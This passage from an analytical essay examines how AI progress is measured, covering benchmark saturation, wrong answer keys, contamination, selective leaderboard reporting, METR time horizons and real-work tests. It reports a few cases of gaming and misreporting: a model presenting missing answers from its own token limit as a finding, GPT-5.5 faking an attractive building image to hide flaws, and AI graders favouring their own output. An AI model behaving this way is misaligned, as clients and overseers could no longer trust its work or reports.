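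Better training data explains some estimates more easily than others. In 2024, Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed passages of text, and Byrnes points out that a better training set helps only a little with that. Scale-dependent gains are a more natural explanation for their estimate. Benchmark scores respond much more to data aimed at particular skills, so data probably has more to do with the higher estimates of 6× to 60× a year. Data would also explain why models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains cannot explain. But Anson Ho isn't sure that data can account for gains this large, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

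*The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) bases its argument on how quickly open models catch up. They were only about four months behind the best closed models. A competitor can collect training data by querying a closed model, but can't see its training settings or design. This evidence is suggestive, but developers also learn methods from published papers, and several Chinese laboratories have described their methods in detail.

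As a better test, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a publicly known training recipe, starting with GPT-2's and ending with that of the open model OLMo-2. They then trained small models with combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10^19 FLOP each. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because perplexity isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text.

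| Improvement, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| The two multiplied | 44× | 1.88× |
| The two together, as measured | about 15× | 1.57× |

Data contributed more than three times as much as the model recipe. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the measured total compute saving is only about a third of the product of the two separate savings. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined their ablations.

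The total of 1.57× a year is well below Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3×. The experiment leaves out synthetic data, text from paid experts and all post-training, and its models are too small to show gains that appear only at scale, so the total underestimates progress at the leading laboratories. However, the share of the gain attributed to data might be too high. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully filtered data, while a large one can learn from nearly everything and would run short of text under strict filtering. Model improvements may also have benefits that FLOP savings don't capture, because many of them stop very large training runs from failing.

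The measured value of a dataset also depends on the test. The Pile, a dataset from 2020, did much worse in this experiment than the smaller collection of web pages from 2019. It includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, while the ten benchmarks contain mostly general questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han expect that tests of programming or problem-solving would have given very different figures.

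## How benchmark scores miss improvement and inflate it

Most efficiency estimates and some corrections to price indices rest on benchmark scores, so errors in the scores carry over to both. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 expert-written questions across many academic subjects, shows how hard a rising score can be to interpret. Phan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. However, Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, unlike the 2025 models, and reviewers have since found errors in hundreds of the questions.

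### Saturation

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built HLE because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which tests models and combines the results into an index, has had to keep replacing its tests. It dropped MMLU-Pro and a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, after top scores reached 90.1% and 96.9%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In September 2026 it also removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

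A saturated test still gives a score, but the score says little about capability. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, a small gain in capability raises the score by

slope × score × (1 − score) × gain in capability.

A benchmark score's sensitivity to capability is proportional to score × (1 − score), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. The same random error in the score therefore causes about five times as much uncertainty about capability at 95% as at 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor* works this out for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A score of 50% corresponds to 161.6 ± 0.75 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a score of 95% corresponds to 176 ± 4. The best score on the index has been rising about 14 points a year, so the first error equals about three weeks of progress and the second more than three months. The calculation exaggerates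 the difference somewhat because it assumes that scores scatter equally at every level, when they scatter less near the top.

A new benchmark can have the opposite problem, with every model scoring near zero. Test designers have to choose between precision and range. A thousand questions of similar difficulty distinguish well only between models near that level. Mixing the difficulty covers more models but measures each one less precisely. Epoch AI finds the same trade-off in its fitted curves, the steepest of which saturate soonest.

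### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key limit how high a model can score. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for scientific research, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of HLE's chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes the HLE team's reply, which put expert disagreement at 18% on a health-focused subset, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

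In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam with help from outside experts and AI models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many corrections changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. On the questions whose wording or answer they changed, models scored 30 to 40 points higher after the correction. The table shows scores on all the text-only questions.

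| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 |

Since GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the corrected questions and 10 points overall, those questions must make up about a quarter of the test. GPT-5.2 scored 14% on them before the correction. A model that did equally badly on these and got every other question right would score about 78% on the original HLE. If that is roughly right, Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% is close to the maximum, and the original exam can't measure much more progress.

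HLE's organisers tried each submitted question on leading models and kept the ones the models got wrong, which helps explain the errors. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer key, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. All 50 faulty questions pass the filter, since no model gives the wrong answer in the key, along with 190 sound ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. The filter also lowered the first scores by removing questions that the models of the time could answer, so part of the rise from 8% comes from the low starting point.

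FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, had even more errors. Epoch AI's introduction to the benchmark described a second review of a sample, which found mistakes in about 1 in 20 problems. Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 42% of the problems had errors, and Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. Errors on that scale could account for the entire 20% that had seemed too hard.

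Correcting a benchmark can create a false jump in a trend if old models keep their old scores. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI avoided this by retesting a selection of notable models on the new version. Their scores rose, and their rankings stayed broadly similar. Statisticians do much the same when they price an old and a new product in the same month.

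Corrections may also push scores too high. Zhai and colleagues compared the answer keys with models' answers, and Epoch AI used AI to flag problems. Both had people make the final decisions, but a wrong key is less likely to be noticed when it matches the models' own mistake. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly objected that the Boskin Commission had looked much harder for errors in one direction. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audits of safety benchmarks and found that procedural details not visible in the reported numbers could produce the conclusions.

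### All-or-nothing scoring

Many benchmarks give credit only for a finished task. FrontierMath awards one point or none for each problem, and in a test of long professional documents that Artificial Analysis uses, an answer must meet every criterion to count. If a task has r steps and a model completes each one with probability q, given that it got the earlier ones right, Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give its chance of finishing as

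score = q^r.

The table shows what happens when q rises by five points a year.

| Year | Success rate per step | Score on 5-step tasks | Score on 20-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 85% | 44% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 6 | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On 20-step tasks, scores barely rise for the first three years and then rise sharply over the next three, although the model improves by the same amount each year. A benchmark with 50 such tasks would usually miss the early gains. A model with a 75% chance of completing each step would be expected to finish 0.2 tasks, and a model with an 80% chance only 0.6, so both would usually score zero.

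The score is a fair measure for someone who needs whole jobs done, because an agent that finishes 12% of its tasks is not much use to them, however reliable each step is. But it is a poor guide to how quickly the underlying skill is improving, and someone who extrapolates from the flat part of the curve will badly underestimate later progress.

Real benchmarks usually show a smoother rise, because their tasks differ in length and models can fix their own mistakes. A model that gets 90% of steps right and then repairs half of its errors ends up with 95% right, which triples its score on 20-step tasks from 12% to 36%. Partial credit also reveals early gains. One workplace benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index scores models by the percentage of objectives they complete, but gives zero if they break anything they were supposed to leave alone.

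### Missing skills and weak set-ups

Progress in a skill goes unrecorded until somebody writes a test for it. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggle to. Older benchmarks miss any gains that earlier models had made in this skill, but they also miss the weakness, which can make models look better than they are. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks behind their capability scale lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only a fraction of economically useful tasks.

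A model's score also depends on the test set-up. Models working on long tasks run inside a scaffold, software that gives them tools and manages their steps. Changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by up to 11 percentage points, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder. On GPQA Diamond, one model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. FrontierMath makes a model submit its answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, so a model that needs more tokens to solve a problem gets no credit for it.

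A set-up that holds every model back equally can leave the trend about right. But testers will understate progress if they keep an old scaffold while newer models learn to use better tools. If they test only the newest models with a better scaffold, they will credit the models with the scaffold's improvement. The 66-point rise on HLE has this second problem, since it compares models with and without tools.

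### Joining tests into one scale

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over many years, so Epoch AI combines many of them into its Capabilities Index. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare people who have answered different questions. According to Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, the theory assumes that each person has a position on a scale that can't be observed directly, and estimates that position from their answers. Each question has a difficulty and a slope, as each benchmark does on the capability scale. A question with a steeper slope separates people near its difficulty more sharply.

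Models that have taken both an old and a new test link the two. Suppose test A has a difficulty of 0, nobody knows the difficulty of test B, and both have a slope of 1. Solving the equation for capability gives

capability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)).

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | | 73% | 4 |

The middle model's 88% on A puts its ability at 2. It scores only 27% on B, so B's difficulty must be one point above the model's ability, at 3. The new model's 73% on B puts its ability one point above B's difficulty, at 4. This places the old and new models four points apart on the same scale, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

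An error in the middle model's score on A would carry over to every model that took only B. Suppose the middle model had seen a few of A's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 84%. Its true capability would then be 1.66, and test B and the new model would each move down by about a third of a point too. The models that took only B would keep their order and the distances between them, but they would all be closer to the old model.

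In practice many models link each pair of tests, so one bad score matters less. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. But averaging won't remove the error if newer models have seen more of the questions on all of them. Unlike standard item response theory, the method uses each benchmark's average score, not the answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark in half would double its weight without adding information. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, since nearly all models still score close to zero on them.

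### Why rankings are firmer than distances

Many errors raise, lower or compress all models' scores without changing their order. When Zhai and colleagues corrected HLE, the seven models in the table kept their order, except that two models that had tied no longer did. But Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, and its lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 to 11.8.

Distances on a capability scale also depend on the curve the analyst assumes. A different curve that still rises with capability could stretch one part of the scale and compress another without changing the models' ranking. The analyst may then see progress speed up or slow down when it hasn't. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data in which capability grew steadily, and it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The speed-up since April 2024 was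 probably real, because separate data showed time horizons doubling every four months instead of every seven, but its size is less certain.

The distances do carry some information. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and it explained 85% of the variation. On that line, the best models' yearly gain of 0.55 points corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. Still, claiming that one model leads another requires fewer assumptions than claiming that its lead has doubled since last year.

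Rankings are much less reliable when models are close together. The ten best models in the 2025 paper were within about 0.2 points of each other, which is less than half a year's progress. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that flawed questions can put weaker models ahead of stronger ones. On the HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 did best before the correction and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

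### Contamination and training towards the test

Contamination means that benchmark questions or answers were in a model's training data. A model can then recall an answer without working it out, so its score overstates what it can do. If a model would honestly get a share a of the questions right and has memorised the answers to a random share m, then

score = a + m × (1 − a).

If a model has memorised a tenth of a test's answers, a score that would have been 60% rises to 64%, and one that would have been 8% rises to about 17%. Contamination therefore adds most to scores on hard tests, where developers and journalists pay most attention to small gains.

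Contamination is a common risk because so much test material is public. Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed reused questions from earlier benchmarks or exams. ForkLog's *Errors Found in OpenAI's Blockchain Benchmark* reports that the security firm OpenZeppelin found contamination and mistakes in EVMbench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in blockchain programs, soon after OpenAI launched it in 2026.

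One way to measure the effect is to write a new, similar test. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), writing about a thousand problems that matched a popular set of school mathematics questions in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored nearly the same. The leading models had probably learned the skill, even if they had seen the old questions. The result may not hold for harder tests, where the formula predicts a larger effect.

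According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, HLE's organisers kept a private set of questions to check for this kind of overfitting. But Scale Labs says on the leaderboard that it does not currently report results on that set, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise in scores since 2025 comes from familiarity with the public questions. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which raises a similar doubt about OpenAI's scores even if the company never trained on the problems.

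Developers can also train a model for a test without using its questions, as Qwen3's developers did with exam-style material. Some of this material teaches a useful skill and some teaches only the format, so a score alone doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to other tasks.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI hired programmers to check the problems in 2024, and the benchmark became the standard measure of coding ability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped using the benchmark. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16%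 of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which may look like a slowdown in coding ability when models were really running out of problems they could pass.

OpenAI also found contamination. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or details of the problem, for some tasks. A bad test may require a function name that the task description never mentions, so a model that remembers the original fix can pass it when a better programmer can't. The benchmark can therefore understate one model's ability and overstate another's.

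OpenAI's audit looked only at problems that models failed, so it could find correct solutions that the tests rejected but not wrong solutions that they accepted. Two 2025 studies looked for the second kind of error. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu ran accepted solutions from three tools through each project's full set of tests, and 7.8% failed. After further checks, they estimated that the benchmark had overstated success rates by 6.2 points. In *UTBoost*, Boxi Yu and colleagues wrote additional tests and found 345 wrong solutions that SWE-bench had accepted, which affected 24% of entries on the Verified leaderboard. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor describes similarly weak tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

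| Audit | Solutions examined | Error found | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Problems that models often failed | Tests rejected correct work | Too low, by up to 16 points at the top |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Solutions that passed | Tests accepted wrong work | Too high, by about 6 points |

Wrongly rejected solutions and wrongly accepted ones partly cancel in a benchmark's score, but the size of each error varies with the model. Wrong rejections matter most for strong models, because they solve nearly everything else. Wrong acceptances matter most for models that produce many solutions that only look right. As models improve, the same flawed benchmark can go from overstating their ability to understating it.

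Such audits are becoming routine. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used AI agents to check 168 benchmarks for hidden dependencies, missing instructions and overly narrow grading. Epoch AI announced its own auditing initiative in October 2026.

### Selective reporting

A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best result will overstate its quality even if every test is honest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues investigated Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two unnamed models' answers and vote for the better one. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, and the copies' ratings differed by 17 points.

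Choosing the highest-rated of many versions can produce a large advantage from random error alone. If all 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points above the true level. Collecting new votes for the chosen version after its release would remove this advantage, but not the gain from choosing a version that voters do prefer even though it is worse at other things. Meta's experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the site, while the version that people could download ranked around 32nd.

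Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to the votes and questions. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together had received 30%. To test the data's effect, the researchers trained a model with different amounts of it. With the largest amount, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site's operators disputed some of the paper's figures and said that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, which may make the rules fair but doesn't correct the published ratings.

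Companies also choose which benchmarks and settings to report when they release a model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run independent tests but people more often cite other figures, and it proposes that outside auditors check every score in a release. Consistent tests by one organisation show a trend more reliably than company announcements do, because companies have little reason to report the tests on which a new model did worse.

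### Score inflation in schools

Education researchers were studying this problem long before language models existed. When a test affects a school's funding or reputation, teachers spend more time on its contents and format. Scores then rise faster than pupils' knowledge, which researchers call score inflation. To measure it, they compare gains on the high-stakes test with gains on a low-stakes test of the same subject, which teachers have no reason to prepare pupils for.

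In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Daniel Koretz and three colleagues studied a large US school district that had replaced its mathematics test. Third-graders' scores fell by about half a school year after the change, then returned to their old level within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year below the pupils who had taken it when it still counted. Pupils had become better at the new test and worse at the old one, with no sign that they knew more mathematics overall.

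Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) compared Kentucky's state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils and has no consequences for them or their schools. They measured gains from 1992 to 1996 in standard deviations, which express a gain relative to the spread of pupils' scores.

| Mathematics, 1992 to 1996 | Gain on Kentucky's test | Gain on NAEP | NAEP gain as a share |
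|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth grade | 0.61 | 0.17 | 28% |
| Eighth grade | 0.52 | 0.13 | 25% |

If NAEP is the better guide, about a quarter of the reported gain was real. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Stephen Klein and three colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, found that gains on the Texas state test were also several times larger than on NAEP. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour narrowed sharply on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP, so inflation had distorted comparisons between groups as well as the overall trend.

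The method's limits affect the size of the estimate more than its direction. The two tests cover somewhat different material, so if a state teaches and tests more geometry, pupils may learn geometry that NAEP barely measures, and the method then counts a real gain as inflation. Pupils may also make less effort on a test that doesn't matter, which lowers their scores but distorts the gain only if their effort changes over time. Conversely, some preparation for the state test may raise NAEP scores without making pupils better at mathematics, and the comparison would miss that inflation.

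The same comparison would work for AI if a benchmark had public and secret versions of similar difficulty, and testers ran both old and new models on each. The gain on the secret version divided by the gain on the public one would show how much of the public gain was real. Artificial Analysis has moved in this direction by giving more weight to private test sets, but a private set only measures a gain if somebody tests the older models on it too, and companies often withdraw those models from sale. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Performance in paid work is another outside check, though it has its own measurement problems.

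## Whether benchmark gains show up in real work

Researchers can check benchmark scores against real work, much as they checked Kentucky's school test scores against NAEP. If a model scores well but does the job badly, the score may be inflated, for instance by contamination. Or the score may be accurate, but the model lacks another skill the job needs, such as working out what a client wants. The measure of the work may also be misleading, because it counts a nearly finished job as a failure or records only part of what people get from the model.

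### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI models in units of human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

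Each model then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. METR estimates α and β for each model. Suppose they come out at 4.2 and 0.6. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so log₂(t) is 4.2 ÷ 0.6 = 7 and the time horizon is 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is 1.39, and the horizon is only 26 minutes.

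The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. It also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's chart makes progress in the 2-to-30-minute range look faster than it was.

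### When models outgrew the tasks

The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only 5 of those 31. The change lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, raised GPT-5's from 2.3 hours to 3.6, and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

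| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), whose author works at METR. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Unless a model fails some tasks, nothing limits how far to the right its curve can go. If the doubling time is 131 days, the interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers about 16 months of progress. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May,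 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The human times may also have errors. People who took more than eight hours failed the task, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and METR leaves failed attempts out of the average. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that counting them would raise models' horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons are therefore much less certain than their growth rate. However, METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks. Their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so the estimated growth rate would be too low.

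In November 2026, METR published a new version of its time horizon plot that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task needs judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new version partly answers Witkin's objections in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks were contrived and the human sample was small and biased.

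### Research tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar figures for tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand to AI agents. Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with each range of task lengths represented by its geometric midpoint, gives rough time horizons for actual work.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
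| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely changed. That estimate is less reliable because it extends a line far beyond the two points it is based on, but the difference in growth is large. On METR's own tasks, the two horizons have grown at similar rates. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

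Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concentrates on the 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability. Naam puts it at about 9 minutes inside Google and, after adjusting upward for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of that gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they would take a capable newcomer, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of three to four times, which messier work could plausibly explain. Naam is right that the benchmark horizon greatly overstates what a company can safely delegate. The claim that real progress is much slower holds at 80% reliability but, on these figures, not at 50%.

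Success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for running models.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how they and four other models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, with people grading the results by the standard Epoch sets for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the full standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

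According to Epoch AI, an earlier round in October covered 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. If the rounds are comparable, Fable gained 17 points on the tasks and 8 on the index, while Astra gained nothing on the tasks and about 5 on the index. With so few tasks, a single one can noticeably move the average, but a 17-point gap between tied models is hard to explain by grading noise alone.

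The failures mostly point to missing skills. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. In November models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* similarly describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

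Two features of the test make models look less capable than they would in everyday use. A score of 65% counts as a failed task, even if an employee could fix the rest in ten minutes. Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove the tasks that models pass, we should expect models to pass none of the rest.

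### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two other tests use paid professional work, and in autumn 2025 they gave very different results for GPT-5. OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues introduced GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations written by professionals with 14 years of experience on average. Other experts compared GPT-5's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's as good or better 38.8% of the time. A month later, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published the *Remote Labor Index*, a set of 240 real freelance projects, and GPT-5 matched the professional on 1.7% of them.

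Both figures can be right because the tasks differ. GDPval's tasks took an expert about seven hours on average and mostly produced documents, spreadsheets or slides. The freelance projects averaged about 29 hours and included animation, architecture and 3D design, which require a model to operate specialised software. GDPval also gives the model a precise brief with the files attached. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the briefs, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out what the job was.

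GDPval soon had little room left to measure improvement. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 the following March. OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, but outsiders can't check an internal test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations badly, by their share of the economy instead of by where the best models matter most. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and cybersecurity. That is useful for tracking the most valuable uses, but it would probably overstate the effect on the average job.

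The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at launch (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*) to 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 about eight months later. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the testers could run only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would be 14.6%. The testers also let agents operate graphical programs, so some of the gain since launch may come from the tools rather than the models.

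Human judges are expensive, so the organisers tried AI judges, which ranked the models correctly but scored them far too generously, giving GPT-5.5 almost three times its true rate of 6.3%. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and only someone who opened its actual 3D model would notice the flaws. The models in Epoch AI's test also preferred their own output to better human work. A benchmark that relies on AI graders can therefore show gains that a paying client wouldn't see.

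### Patches that pass the tests

The people who maintain the software are the obvious outside judges for coding benchmarks. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the automated tests on 38% of them, but none of the patches the researchers reviewed was ready to use. The usual problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

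In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a follow-up by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate already adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, as they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had adopted. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as human programmers normally do, and some of the rejected patches would surely have needed only small repairs.

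If maintainers would accept half of the passing patches every year, a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 80% means the share of usable patches rises from 20% to 40%. The benchmark overstates that share and its gain in percentage points, but correctly shows that it doubled. Whitfill and colleagues found some evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, as in this example.

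### Randomised trials of developer speed

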